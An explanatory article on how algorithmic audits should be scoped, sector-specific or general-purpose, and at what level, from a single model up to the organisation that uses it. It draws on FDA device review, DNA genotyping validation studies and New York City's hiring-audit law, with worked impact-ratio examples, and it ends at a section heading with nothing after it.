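# Algorithmic audits: sector-specific or general-purpose, and what exactly should be audited

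## What an algorithmic audit is and the two choices behind it

An algorithmic audit is an independent assessment of an automated system, or part of one, against stated expectations, to hold someone accountable for what the system does. These systems screen job applicants, set credit limits, help doctors read scans and rank search results. Auditors include consultancies paid by the audited company, as well as journalists, academics and campaigners who work without its cooperation. Governments have also taken up the idea. A US request for comment in the Federal Register (2023) cites the European Union's Digital Services Act, which requires audits of very large online platforms, and New York City's law on bias audits for automated hiring tools.

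Anyone who writes such a law must make two choices, and people disagree about both. The first is whether audits should be designed for a single industry, such as hiring or banking, or follow the same scheme for every use. The second is what the auditor should examine: a trained model, the model and its data, a finished product containing several models, or the organisation that builds or uses it.

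### The parts of an audit

People use "audit" loosely, for anything from a company's checks before launch to a newspaper investigation. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) defines it more narrowly as "any independent assessment of an identified audit target" that measures the target against articulated expectations, with the stated or implied purpose of accountability. Independence excludes the engineers who built the system, though a sufficiently separate team in the same company can qualify. Requiring an identified target excludes experiments on models that researchers trained only for the experiment. But a widely used open-source model may stand in for a closed product, as when auditors of the exam-monitoring company Proctorio tested OpenCV, the open-source software its product used. The accountability requirement excludes papers that study fairness in the abstract without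 seeking consequences for anyone.

That definition leaves open how the auditor gets from evidence to a verdict. Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, fill in the steps, borrowing from financial auditing. Their criteria are conditions that an auditor can verify or observe, and that the system must satisfy jointly to comply with a given law or standard. Each criterion has to be precise enough for the auditor to form an unambiguous opinion from evidence within reach. The evidence can come from the auditor's own tests, or from tests and documents that the audited company produces and the auditor then checks. Lam and colleagues build their procedure on the second route, partly because an auditor who runs the tests may lack the distance to judge them, but they grant that direct testing guards better against rubber-stamping. (All six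 authors list an affiliation with BABL AI, a company that sells such audits.)

An audit then needs a conclusion, such as a pass or a fail, and a recipient who can act on it, whether a regulator, a customer, a court or the public. For audits of the most advanced AI companies, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends a report in a standard format that sets out the scope, the level of assurance, the conclusions and the reasoning behind them. The recipient matters as much as the report. The hiring-software company HireVue defined the scope of the audit it commissioned from the consultancy ORCAA. According to Birhane and colleagues, HireVue announced changes, including an end to facial analysis, only after a privacy group filed a formal complaint with the Federal Trade Commission, and critics accused the company of misrepresenting ORCAA's findings.

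An audit has five parts: a target, criteria, evidence, a conclusion, and a recipient with the power to act. The criteria are often the weakest part. Like the older auditing professions, *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) assumes "predefined standards" when it defines an audit, but for many AI systems no agreed standard exists. Respondents to the US consultation disagreed about whether independent audits are possible before such a standard exists, according to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration's *AI System Evaluations* (2024).

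A developer's own testing, however good, usually fails the condition of independence. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) sets out the three conventional types of audit: a first-party audit, which a company conducts on its own products; a second-party audit, which a customer or other contractual partner conducts or commissions; and a third-party audit, which an ostensibly independent body conducts, usually under standards fixed in advance. Researchers use the terms "internal" and "external" inconsistently. Birhane and colleagues call a consultancy hired by the audited company an "internal" auditor, because a contract links the two, while Lam and colleagues call it "external" if strict safeguards against conflicts of interest are in place. Raji and colleagues sensibly recommend looking past the label and asking who chose the auditor, who pays, what the auditor may see and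 what happens to the report.

An audit determines whether a system meets a particular requirement, while an impact assessment produces a more open-ended result, such as a ranked list of risks or a discussion of trade-offs. The organisation responsible for the system usually conducts the impact assessment itself. An impact assessment of a hiring tool might examine whether an employer should automate screening at all, and who would be worse off if it did. In practice the two overlap, and policy documents use "assessment" and "audit" without standard definitions, as the request in the Federal Register acknowledges.

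### A hiring product and its impact ratio

Take an invented hiring product. A software company builds it and sells it to employers, which makes the company the developer. A retail chain uses it to decide which applicants for store-manager jobs will meet a recruiter, which makes the chain the deployer. Three models do the work:

- A CV parser turns each uploaded CV into fields: job titles, dates, qualifications.
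- A ranking model turns those fields into a score from 0 to 100.
- A language model reads the transcript of a recorded interview and gives it another score from 0 to 100.

The product averages the two scores, and every applicant who reaches the cut-off goes through. The retail chain sets the cut-off, at present 70.

Each of the three is a trained model, which is the fixed result of training and turns inputs into outputs. The training data are the examples used to build a model. The parser learned from CVs that people had labelled by hand, and the ranking model learned from records of whom earlier customers hired and rejected. Another company trained the language model on a broad range of text so that it could serve many uses, which makes it a foundation model. The software company then adapted it with interviews that recruiters had scored, which are also training data. The multi-model product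 consists of the three models, the averaging rule, the cut-off and the screens that recruiters look at.

A common test for such a product is the impact ratio, which compares how often it selects members of different groups. In the form that New York City's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools* gives for tools that select people, the formula is:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most-selected group

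Suppose 250 men and 200 women apply, and 100 of the men and 60 of the women reach the cut-off. The selection rates are 40% for men and 30% for women. Men are the most-selected group, so the impact ratio for women is 0.30 ÷ 0.40, or 0.75.

Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in US employment practice, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of adverse impact, so 0.75 would call for an explanation. The rule comes from federal guidelines that may be withdrawn. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that they adopt an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the federal law against employment discrimination. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that a proposal to rescind them has gone to the White House for review. The ratio is a simple division that anyone could still compute if the threshold were dropped.

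If the retail chain lowers its cut-off to 60, and 150 men and 110 women get through, the selection rates are 60% and 55%, and the impact ratio for women rises to about 0.92. The same three models, without any retraining, can fall above or below the four-fifths line depending on the cut-off the employer enters on a settings page.

### What "sector-specific" can mean

A sector-specific audit has criteria, tests or auditors designed for one industry or one type of decision. A general-purpose audit applies in the same form across industries. "General-purpose" describes the audit scheme here. EU law also uses the term "general-purpose AI model" to mean a foundation model, and an audit of such a model may be sector-specific or general-purpose. In its request for comment, the US government asked whether accountability rules should be "sectoral or horizontal, or some combination of the two".

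An audit can be specific to a sector through the body that orders it, its criteria, its test method or the auditor's qualifications. These four properties are separate, so one audit can combine sector-specific and general-purpose elements. Designers of audit schemes can likewise set several features independently. Raji and colleagues, comparing schemes in fields from finance to nursing homes, distinguish scope, independence, privileges such as access, professional standards for auditors, and what must follow the audit.

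| What may be sector-specific | Sector-specific form for the hiring product | General form for the same product |
|---|---|---|
| Who orders the audit | A hiring law or a labour regulator | A law that covers AI in every use |
| The criteria | The standards of employment-discrimination law | Common requirements on accuracy and documentation |
| The test method | A study of whether scores predict performance as a store manager | A check of whether the same input always gets the same score |
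| The auditor's qualifications | Expertise in personnel selection | Accreditation to audit software of any kind |

Real audit schemes combine sector-specific and general-purpose elements. New York City requires audits only for hiring and promotion, but the impact ratio would work equally well for loan approvals, and the city's test of an auditor's independence concerns ties to the tool and the companies involved, not knowledge of recruitment. In banking, the Federal Reserve's 2011 guidance on model risk comes from a sectoral supervisor and binds no one outside finance, but its central requirement, critical analysis by objective and informed people who can identify a model's limitations, would suit a hospital unchanged.

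An argument for one of the four properties therefore does not apply to the others. Someone who thinks that only a specialist can judge a hiring test has a reason to want specialist auditors, but may still want a single AI law to require the audit. Most of the difficulty is probably in the criteria. The request for comment also included the question of where terms such as "fair", "safe" and "effective" can keep one meaning across sectors and where they must change with the use. A general-purpose audit can work only if enough of these terms keep one meaning.

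Researchers are working on both sector-specific and general-purpose audits. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) reviewed 58 documents on AI audits that look at how parts of a system fit together. Healthcare was the application in 34.5% of them and hiring in 12.1%, while 31.0% discussed audits for any application. Nearly two-thirds of the documents conceptualise or propose an approach rather than apply an existing one, so these percentages reflect what researchers are designing more than what auditors do.

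### What the auditor examines

The unit of analysis is the object that an audit examines and draws its conclusion about. For the hiring product, an auditor could take the ranking model alone and feed it test CVs. The auditor could also check the hiring records the model learned from for past discrimination. A larger unit is the whole product as the retail chain has configured it, including the cut-off. An even larger unit is the organisation, where the auditor would examine how the software company decides that a model is ready for sale, or whether the chain's recruiters ever overrule a score.

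An audit can support conclusions only about what its evidence covers. According to Davis and colleagues, one condition that aerospace certification imposes on audits is that testers gather evidence at the same level as the requirement, so a fault of the whole system calls for a test of the whole system. An auditor who has seen only the ranking model can describe its scores but cannot determine the women's impact ratio of 0.75, which also depends on the parser, the interview scores and the cut-off.

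In question 16(a) of its 2023 request for comment, NTIA asked whether accountability mechanisms should "focus narrowly on the technical characteristics of a defined model and relevant data" or cover other aspects of the "socio-technical system", including the system in which the AI is embedded. It also asked when each scope is better and how an auditor can make the limits of the scope clear to outsiders. Elsewhere in the request, NTIA favored the broader scope, saying that the most useful audits extend beyond technical matters to governance and purpose. It acknowledged that this is difficult in practice when several companies share responsibility for a system, because the auditor has to decide whose data, which models and whose decisions to include. The request drew more than 1,400 comments, according to NTIA's *AI Accountability Policy Report* (2024), which treats audits as one link in a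 chain from information to consequences.

The comments did not settle the question. EU law now distinguishes a foundation model from the system a company creates by integrating it into a product, and attaches different duties to each. Davis and colleagues cite a 2025 count by Rismani and colleagues in which more than 57% of measures for responsible AI target the model and only 3% target the full system. These measures include more than audits, so the count is better evidence of the field's strong focus on models than of what any audit regime covers.

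The largest survey of audits proper is by Birhane and colleagues, who collected 341 academic studies from 2018 to 2022, mostly from computing conferences, and sorted them by target. One group examined products, models or algorithms, and another examined training or benchmark datasets. "Ecosystem" audits looked at the communities and institutions around a system, as when researchers held workshops on child-welfare algorithms with front-line workers and affected families. The remaining studies were commentary on auditing itself. Birhane and colleagues also counted the abstracts in each group that use the word "accountability" or "accountable". The group totals below are calculated from the published counts and percentages, and they add up to 337 because four studies had no abstract.

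| Target of the study | Abstracts | Mention accountability | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product, model or algorithm | 212 | 29 | 13.7% |
| Data | 46 | 4 | 8.7% |
| Ecosystem | 15 | 5 | 33.3% |
| Commentary on auditing | 64 | 18 | 28.1% |

The table shows where academic effort went. Leaving commentary aside, more than three-quarters of the studies fall in the first group and about one in eighteen in the ecosystem group. The table is not enough to conclude that wider audits do more to hold people to account, because the ecosystem share rests on five abstracts out of fifteen, and a word in an abstract shows what the authors had in mind, not whether any company changed its behaviour.

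The survey is more limited on the dispute over what unit to audit. Birhane and colleagues put products, models and algorithms into one category because auditors study them with similar methods. An audit of the ranking model alone would fall into the same category as an audit of the whole hiring product, although the choice between those two is a large part of what NTIA was asking about. Birhane and colleagues also want future audits to look beyond the product and the model to everything around them, but they find that audits have more effect when they name a specific target and make specific demands of it.

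## The case for sector-specific audits

*AI Now Report 2018* (Whittaker, Crawford and colleagues, 2018) recommended first that governments expand the powers of sector agencies to "oversee, audit, and monitor" AI in their own domains. The report came from the AI Now Institute, a New York University research centre that studies the social effects of AI. Whittaker and colleagues argued that health, education, criminal justice and welfare have separate histories, rules and hazards, so a national AI safety body or a general certification scheme would struggle to gather the expertise each one needs. They wanted regulators to focus on what a system does within a domain more than on the technology itself, and took as their models the US agencies that oversee aircraft and road vehicles.

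Five years later, NTIA received similar advice in its consultation, much of it from business. MITRE (2023), a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, advised the country to rely on its existing sector regulators and equip them for AI, though it also complained that no overarching framework organised the many proposals. Johnson & Johnson, which sells drugs and medical devices, wanted rules that were "contextual, proportional and use-case specific". SIFMA, the securities industry's trade association, preferred flexible principles for AI that a firm buys from outside, with sector regulators adding specific requirements where needed, and pointed to New York's cybersecurity rules for financial companies as a model. Ernst & Young doubted that uniform requirements would be practical across sectors, or even within one. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, wrote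 as an individual that accountability "should depend on business sector". NTIA largely agreed, but also wanted some cross-sector capacity in government.

AI Now and the companies favored the same idea for different reasons. AI Now wanted stronger agencies, whereas a bank or device maker that already answers to one regulator has an obvious interest in avoiding a second. AI Now also became warier of audits. In August 2023, it and two other advocacy groups warned against regimes that "rely primarily on auditing", especially where the company runs the audit or hires the auditor.

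The argument itself has four premises:

1. What counts as an error or a harm depends on the domain.
2. The law already supplies criteria, domain by domain.
3. Judging an audit's results takes knowledge of the domain, and data on what happened to people in it.
4. Sector regulators can already inspect companies and penalise them.

If all four hold, an auditor who works in one sector will ask better questions than a generalist, and there will be a regulator to act on the answers.

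### Testing the premises

No single pass mark suits both a system that reads chest scans and one that compares DNA, even if each raises a false alarm in 1% of cases. A false alarm on a chest scan means a second appointment for a healthy patient, while a false DNA match can place an innocent person at a crime scene. Przemyslaw Grabowicz and colleagues made this point to NTIA by comparing AI with medicines, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) restricts drug by drug. They wrote that AI has "too many applications for a single set of rules".

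Some risks do cross sectors, though. NTIA found such risks in foundation models and in specialised systems used for unintended purposes. A language model that produces false statements will do so for both a hospital and a bank. Ernst & Young's remark about differences within a sector also raises a problem for sector-specific audits, because a hospital's billing software may have more in common with a bank's software than with the program that reads the hospital's scans. Defenders can reply that auditors should set criteria for each type of decision, as Johnson & Johnson's phrase "use-case specific" implies. That answers the objection, but it means that the type of decision matters more than the industry, which is only a rough guide to it.

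The premise about existing law is strongest in heavily regulated fields. An auditor of a credit model does not have to invent a standard of fair lending, because legislators and courts have spent decades developing one. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023) pointed out to NTIA that many sectors have their own rules, and Intel identified sectoral laws that apply to harms from AI.

Those laws leave gaps between them. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, drew on ten evidence sessions and more than 70 written submissions. It called the British legal landscape "patchy and confused" and warned that people would suffer harm without any route to redress. It also objected that AI developers can too easily pass liability on to deployers, who are often worse placed to spot or prevent a risk. Supporters of sector rules can answer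 that legislators could extend each law, and that a general law would still have to spell out what unfairness means in lending or in hiring. Extending each law would address gaps within a sector, but it would do much less about a company that sells the same model to every sector and may answer to no sector regulator.

Domain knowledge matters most when an auditor interprets the results. An auditor checking whether a scan-reading program missed tumours needs to know which patients had them, and needs a doctor's view of which misses mattered. Hospitals have the patient records and employ the doctors. Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP, 2023) drew a similar lesson from financial and sustainability reporting, where standard setters have found that they must base their standards on the specifics of each sector.

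But a regulator that understands medicine or aviation may not understand machine learning, and NTIA concluded that some sector regulators lack the expertise to define and carry out accountability measures for AI. Each agency would need AI specialists, but a central body would need experts in every sector it covered. The agencies already employ those experts and could borrow engineers from a shared pool.

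A regulator that already has inspectors and can withdraw a licence can act on a bad audit at once. The best objection to relying on existing regulators is that they lack money and coordination. According to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*, regulators warned the Joint Committee on Human Rights in February 2026 that legal powers alone would not be enough, and called for more money and closer cooperation. A new general regulator would also need money, and would start with no inspectors or precedents, so the shortage of funds is a weak argument for creating one. The lack of coordination is a better argument. At least 13 British regulators have remits that touch on AI, and the committee found that no single body coordinates the regulation of AI in Britain.

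### Medical devices

Medicine comes closest to satisfying all four premises. The FDA's review of medical devices has all five parts of an audit, although the agency does not call it one: a target (the device for a stated medical use), criteria in law, evidence that the manufacturer submits and FDA staff check, a verdict, and an agency that can keep the product off the market. The FDA has authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices since 1995, most of them in radiology, cardiology and neurology, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026).

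The evidence the FDA requires from a manufacturer depends on the device's risk. Most AI devices so far count as moderate-risk, and most have reached the market through the 510(k) procedure. Under this procedure, the manufacturer must show that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, based on its intended use, technological characteristics and performance in tests. A novel device of low or moderate risk can go through a "de novo" request instead. For a high-risk device, the manufacturer must produce clinical evidence before the FDA will approve it. Manufacturers must report adverse events once a device is on sale, whatever its risk class. The 510(k) procedure is the weakest part of this system as an audit, because a new device can pass by matching an older one, which does not prove that patients do better.

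Software that changes after it has been audited is a problem for any auditor. The FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and assumes that it will stay much the same, so a manufacturer that changes it generally has to file again. In 2022 Congress gave manufacturers another option, the predetermined change control plan, which they submit together with the device. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the FDA's final, non-binding guidance for AI devices, recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, the method for developing, validating and releasing them, and their likely impact.

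Take an invented program that looks for collapsed lungs on X-rays from two brands of machine. Its maker expects to add a third brand next year, and a plan for that might run as follows:

- **Change:** retrain the model with images from the third brand.
- **Method:** have radiologists label the new images, then test the retrained model on images it has never seen. It must find at least 92% of collapsed lungs, the same share as the version under review.
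- **Impact:** check whether accuracy has dropped on the first two brands, and withhold the update if it has.

The FDA reviews this plan along with the original program. If the retrained model passes, the maker can release it without a new submission. If the maker later wants the program to look for tumours too, the plan does not cover that change. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that the guidance also explains which modifications still require a new submission.

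This plan is a sensible way to audit a product that keeps changing, because the agency approves the test in advance and the manufacturer cannot switch to an easier one later. However, Patryk Dabek of Washington University and colleagues examined devices from 2023 to 2025 and found that most makers of AI devices had no such plan, according to RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*.

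The FDA, however, has authority only over software that meets the legal definition of a device. Congress has excluded administrative software, general wellness apps, patient records and some programs that advise doctors, provided the doctor can independently review the basis for the advice. An AI system that decides which patients get the earliest appointments could affect their health without FDA review. According to the Congressional Research Service, the agency has recently taken a somewhat deregulatory approach to wellness products and decision support.

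The FDA also knows less about devices in use than about devices under review. Congress has told it to report on whether it needs new powers to monitor how AI devices perform after release, and in September 2025 the agency asked the public how best to measure this. Its January 2025 draft guidance on managing AI devices over their whole life stressed transparency and bias, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Releases Draft Guidance on AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The final version is on the B-list of the FDA's guidance agenda. As of June 2026 the agency did not appear to have authorised any device based on generative AI, and some people doubt that device law suits such products. One proposal is to regulate them more like health-care providers.

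### DNA software that meets its field's standard

Forensic DNA analysis also has its own experts and its own audit standard, and judges can exclude evidence that fails. Jin, Asemota and colleagues (2026), in *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, found that audits in this field can meet the standard and still miss its purpose. They studied probabilistic genotyping software, which US crime laboratories use to interpret samples that may mix DNA from several people. An analyst gives the software the crime-scene sample, the suspect's profile and an estimate of how many people contributed to the sample. The software then calculates a likelihood ratio:

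likelihood ratio = probability of the evidence if the suspect contributed ÷ probability of the evidence if the suspect did not

For a three-person mixture, the first case might be the suspect and two unknown people, and the second case three unknown people. A ratio of 1,000 means the evidence is 1,000 times more probable if the suspect contributed. The makers of STRmix, one of the two leading products, say laboratories worldwide have used it in more than 690,000 cases.

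Before a laboratory uses such software in casework, it must complete a validation study, which Jin and colleagues treat as an audit. It is closest to a second-party audit, since the laboratory is the software company's customer. The standards board of the American Academy of Forensic Sciences issued the standard for these studies, ASB 018, in 2020. Judges rely on the studies. Two federal courts have excluded the software's results because the sample fell outside the range the laboratory had validated, and another court treated compliance with the standard as a reason to admit them.

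Jin and colleagues found five validation reports in a public repository, all for STRmix. Two were from New York City and one each from Colorado, Palm Beach and Maryland. They extracted every requirement for laboratories that contained the word "shall", read any ambiguous wording as leniently as possible, and looked in each report for a passage that would satisfy each requirement. All five reports passed. They then used the standard and its factsheet to work out what the drafters wanted an audit to achieve, and compared that with what the laboratories had done.

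The results fell short at every stage, from the choice of target to the final report. The software's output depends heavily on the analyst's estimate of the number of contributors, and in one New York study the analysts guessed too low for 25 of 40 five-person mixtures. Palm Beach and Maryland gave the software the true number, which an analyst on a real case does not know. Their tests therefore covered only the software, although a court receives a result that depends on both the software and the analyst.

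Many of the reports also lacked an explicit pass mark. Maryland's laboratory did not state what results it expected, but concluded that the software had performed "as expected" after tests in which the false positive rate went as high as 1.3% and the false negative rate as high as 16%. It used a single four-person sample to check whether repeated runs give similar answers, while New York had used eight samples. None of the five laboratories used the failures it observed to rule out any type of DNA sample, although setting such limits was the main purpose of the tests.

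Jin and colleagues trace these gaps to the standard's wording. A laboratory must "address" accuracy, "consider" the effect of a wrong number of contributors and perform "sufficient" studies, all of which it can do with very little testing. It must test samples that represent its intended casework, but it need not state what that casework is. The standard is also vague about who does the work. An opening memo in Colorado's report indicates that ESR, the company whose copyright appears on the report, submitted the summary and the data files.

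The study is small. Jin and colleagues had only five reports, out of about 100 that they estimate exist. Laboratories completed three of them before the standard came out, and only Maryland claimed to comply with it. The study is also lenient by design, and an accreditation body might read "sufficient" more strictly. Two of the five authors frequently testify as expert witnesses in cases involving this kind of software. The study is good evidence of what the standard permits but much weaker evidence of how most laboratories behave.

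Even so, it weakens the premise about domain knowledge. A forensic-science body wrote the standard under procedures meant to balance competing interests, yet the standard fitted existing practice so well that reports from before 2020 already met it. Specialists bring their field's habits as well as its knowledge. Jin and colleagues recommend that people outside the laboratories, including defence lawyers, help draft such standards.

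Finding the faults also took specialists. A generalist would probably not know that mixtures of relatives' DNA produce more false positives, or think to check whether a laboratory had tested them. But several of the missing requirements have little to do with DNA. An auditor in a hospital or a bank could also insist that the organisation set its pass mark in advance and test the tool with the people who will operate it. The FDA's advantage over the forensic system may owe less to medical knowledge than to its position as an outside agency, since a crime laboratory judges a product that it wants to use.

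### US and UK policy in 2026

Both governments favoured existing regulators in 2026, mainly as an alternative to creating a new one. In March the White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) advised Congress not to create any new federal rulemaking body for AI, and instead to support AI applications in each sector through existing regulators "with subject matter expertise" and industry-led standards. This recommendation shares the premise about domain knowledge, but it appears in a chapter on removing barriers to innovation, and the document proposes neither audits nor the wider agency powers that AI Now had wanted.

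The White House also asked Congress to override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens", which could include a state's audit requirement for a single industry. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) explains that the framework creates no legal obligations and does not direct any agency to act.

Britain has no single AI statute either. *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that the country relies on regulators and laws in areas such as data protection, product safety and employment. The September article quoted a government spokesperson as saying that "we should not assume" this framework will always be sufficient. Two days earlier, the Joint Committee on Human Rights had called for an AI Bill and a new regulator. The minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, did not rule these out. In a letter to another parliamentary committee, Narayan (2026) wrote that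 the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

Britain already supplements its sector regulators with a central body for the most advanced models. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, told Parliament in October that the country "cannot rely solely on the companies" to assess these models' risks. The AI Security Institute, a government body with more than 100 technical specialists, was testing the latest models, and officials were planning how to respond when AI agents cause serious harm. The institute examines the models themselves, whatever sector they are used in, and depends on access that the government has had to negotiate with the developers.

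New legislation looks some way off. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government wants international agreement on safeguards first and hopes to use its G20 presidency in 2027 to get it. EconoTimes' *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight* (2026) reports that on 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, defended sector-based oversight and rejected mandatory outside testing before release. He argued that Britain depends on advanced American systems and that stricter rules could make them harder to obtain. That is a reason for fewer rules of any kind, but it has no bearing on whether a medical regulator audits medical software better than a generalist would.

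## New York City's hiring audits as a test of the sector-specific approach

New York City's Local Law 144 requires audits for a single type of decision and makes employers publish the results, so outsiders can check what the law has produced. The City Council passed it in November 2021, and the city has enforced it since 5 July 2023. New York was the first jurisdiction to require bias audits of commercial algorithmic systems (Wright et al., *Null Compliance*, 2024).

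The law covers hiring and promotion in every industry. NYU Langone Health, a hospital system, asked for health care to be exempt because it feared that the law's notice period would delay hiring. It had received 368,536 applications for 12,796 posts in a year (comment on DCWP's rule page, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*, 2023). The final rule kept the notice period.

### What the law requires

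City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) applies to software that uses machine learning, statistical modelling or similar techniques to produce a score, classification or recommendation. The employer must also use that output to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, gave this phrase a narrow meaning in DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). A tool counts only if the employer does one of three things:

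- relies on the tool's output alone;
- gives the output more weight than any other criterion;
- lets the output overrule conclusions from other sources, including people.

The retail chain in the invented hiring example sends an applicant to a recruiter only if the product's score reaches 70, so the law applies. If the chain gave the score and a manager's reading of the CV equal weight, it could argue that the law did not apply. The law would not cover the CV parser on its own, because the rule excludes tools that only convert or transcribe text.

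The employer or employment agency that uses the tool must have it audited. The software vendor has no such duty, though in practice it may arrange the audit. In one of DCWP's examples, an employer asks its vendor for an audit, and the vendor gives an independent auditor data from several customers.

The auditor calculates each group's selection rate and impact ratio if the tool selects applicants or sorts them into classes. If the tool scores applicants, the auditor replaces the selection rate with a scoring rate, the share of a group scoring above the median of the whole sample. The auditor compares groups by sex, race or ethnicity, and the two combined, such as Black women and white men. If a group makes up less than 2% of the data, the auditor may leave out its ratio, but must explain why and still give its numbers.

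The law sets no threshold for failing an audit. In DCWP's example of a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit", the impact ratio for Asian women is 0.33. Under this law, an employer could publish that figure and keep using the tool.

The data for an audit must normally come from real use of the tool, by one employer or several. An employer may rely on other employers' data only if it has contributed its own or has never used the tool. If there is too little real data for a statistically significant audit, the auditor may use test data, and the published summary must explain how the auditor obtained it.

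The employer must post the summary on its website, with the date of the audit, the source of the data, the rates and ratios, the number of people whose sex or race is unknown, and the date it began using the tool. It must also notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool on them, and tell them how to request an alternative process, although it need not offer one. An audit is valid for a year, even if the software changes. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and every day of unlawful use is a separate violation.

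### The calculation on the hiring product

The table below applies both calculations to the retail chain's 450 applicants. All the numbers are invented, and every applicant is either Black or white to keep the table short. The median score is 62, and the chain's cut-off is 70.

| Group | Applicants | Above the median | Scoring rate | Impact ratio at the median | Reached the cut-off | Selection rate | Impact ratio at the cut-off |
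|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 250 | 130 | 52.0% | 1.00 | 100 | 40.0% | 1.00 |
| Women | 200 | 95 | 47.5% | 0.91 | 60 | 30.0% | 0.75 |
| White | 270 | 141 | 52.2% | 1.00 | 107 | 39.6% | 1.00 |
| Black | 180 | 84 | 46.7% | 0.89 | 53 | 29.4% | 0.74 |
| White men | 150 | 81 | 54.0% | 1.00 | 64 | 42.7% | 1.00 |
| Black men | 100 | 49 | 49.0% | 0.91 | 36 | 36.0% | 0.84 |
| White women | 120 | 60 | 50.0% | 0.93 | 43 | 35.8% | 0.84 |
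| Black women | 80 | 35 | 43.8% | 0.81 | 17 | 21.3% | 0.50 |

At the cut-off, the ratio is 0.75 for women and 0.74 for Black applicants, but only 0.50 for Black women. An audit that compared sexes and races separately, without the combined categories, would miss the largest gap.

The choice between the two calculations matters even more. The software company sells a product that scores applicants, and each customer sets its own cut-off, so an auditor would probably treat the product as a scoring tool and publish the ratios at the median. Those ratios are all above 0.8. But the chain's applicants have to score at least 70, and Black women do so at half the rate of white men. The chain could therefore comply fully with the law while publishing reassuring ratios for a cut-off it does not use.

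### What the law's unit of analysis leaves out

Under the law, auditors test the output of a single tool, and they may pool data from employers that use it in different ways. The median is convenient for pooled data because those employers have no common cut-off. Holistic AI, a company that conducts these audits, warned DCWP in January 2023 that the measure could be misleading when scores have two peaks. If men's scores cluster around 30 and 90 while women's cluster around 60, about half of each group could score above the median, yet only men would reach a cut-off of 70.

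The law does not require anyone to examine the training data either. According to Wright and colleagues, employers typically lease these tools, and neither they nor their auditors usually have direct access to the developer's training data or to how its software works. An auditor might find that the ranking model scores women lower, but could not trace the gap to the hiring records the model learned from. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that the rules leave the auditor to decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

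The audit covers one point in the hiring process. It does not examine who saw the job advertisement or what the recruiter did after the interview. It also does not compare the tool with the people it replaced, so an applicant who learns that a tool has an impact ratio of 0.85 cannot tell whether a human reader would be fairer. The way scores are displayed to the recruiter can also affect who gets an interview. Lam and colleagues, who conduct audits under this law, give the example of an interface that splits candidates across several pages, which makes those on the first page much more likely to be interviewed. In addition to the statistical test, they require two things that the law does not. Someone at the audited company must be accountable for bias, and the company must have assessed the tool's risks.

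The audits also omit age, disability and pregnancy, which are long-standing grounds for discrimination in hiring. In 2023, the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) settled its first case of algorithmic hiring bias, in which the tutoring company iTutorGroup paid $365,000 over software that automatically rejected older applicants. That software could have had perfect ratios for sex and race in an audit under Local Law 144.

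### What employers published

In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students at Cornell University look for audits as a job applicant might. The students searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers then checked the students' findings and emailed the employers to ask whether the students had missed anything.

The researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in New York, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice. Only 11 employers in the whole sample had posted both in a form that complied with the law as the researchers interpreted it.

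These figures do not show that 95% of employers broke the law. An employer with no audit on its website may not use such a tool, may have decided that its tool falls outside the definition, or may be hiding a bad result. An outsider cannot tell which, and Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that replied to their emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but avoided them for New York jobs because of the law.

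The sample leans towards professional jobs because most of the employers were included for having hired Cornell graduates. The researchers also added employers that they already knew had posted audits, which could make the 5% rate too high. On the other hand, the students did not submit applications, so they could not see notices that employers sent by email.

In the audits that employers did post, only nine of the 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. One reason may be that employers with worse results chose not to post them. Wright and colleagues report some results from interviews with people in the audit industry, which Lara Groves and colleagues conducted for a companion study, *Auditing Work* (2024). Interviewees said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule, and several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. These are impressions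 rather than counts, and auditors have a commercial interest in the subject. But they fit what Wright and colleagues found, including one employer that had taken down an audit with ratios below 0.8 in two categories.

Local Law 144 does not penalise a low ratio, but an employer has good reason to keep such an audit private, because a rejected applicant or the EEOC could use it as evidence of discrimination. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum fine for not publishing at $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, which is more than iTutorGroup paid. A fine of that size could outweigh the risk of a lawsuit only if employers expected the city to impose it.

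### What the published audits contain

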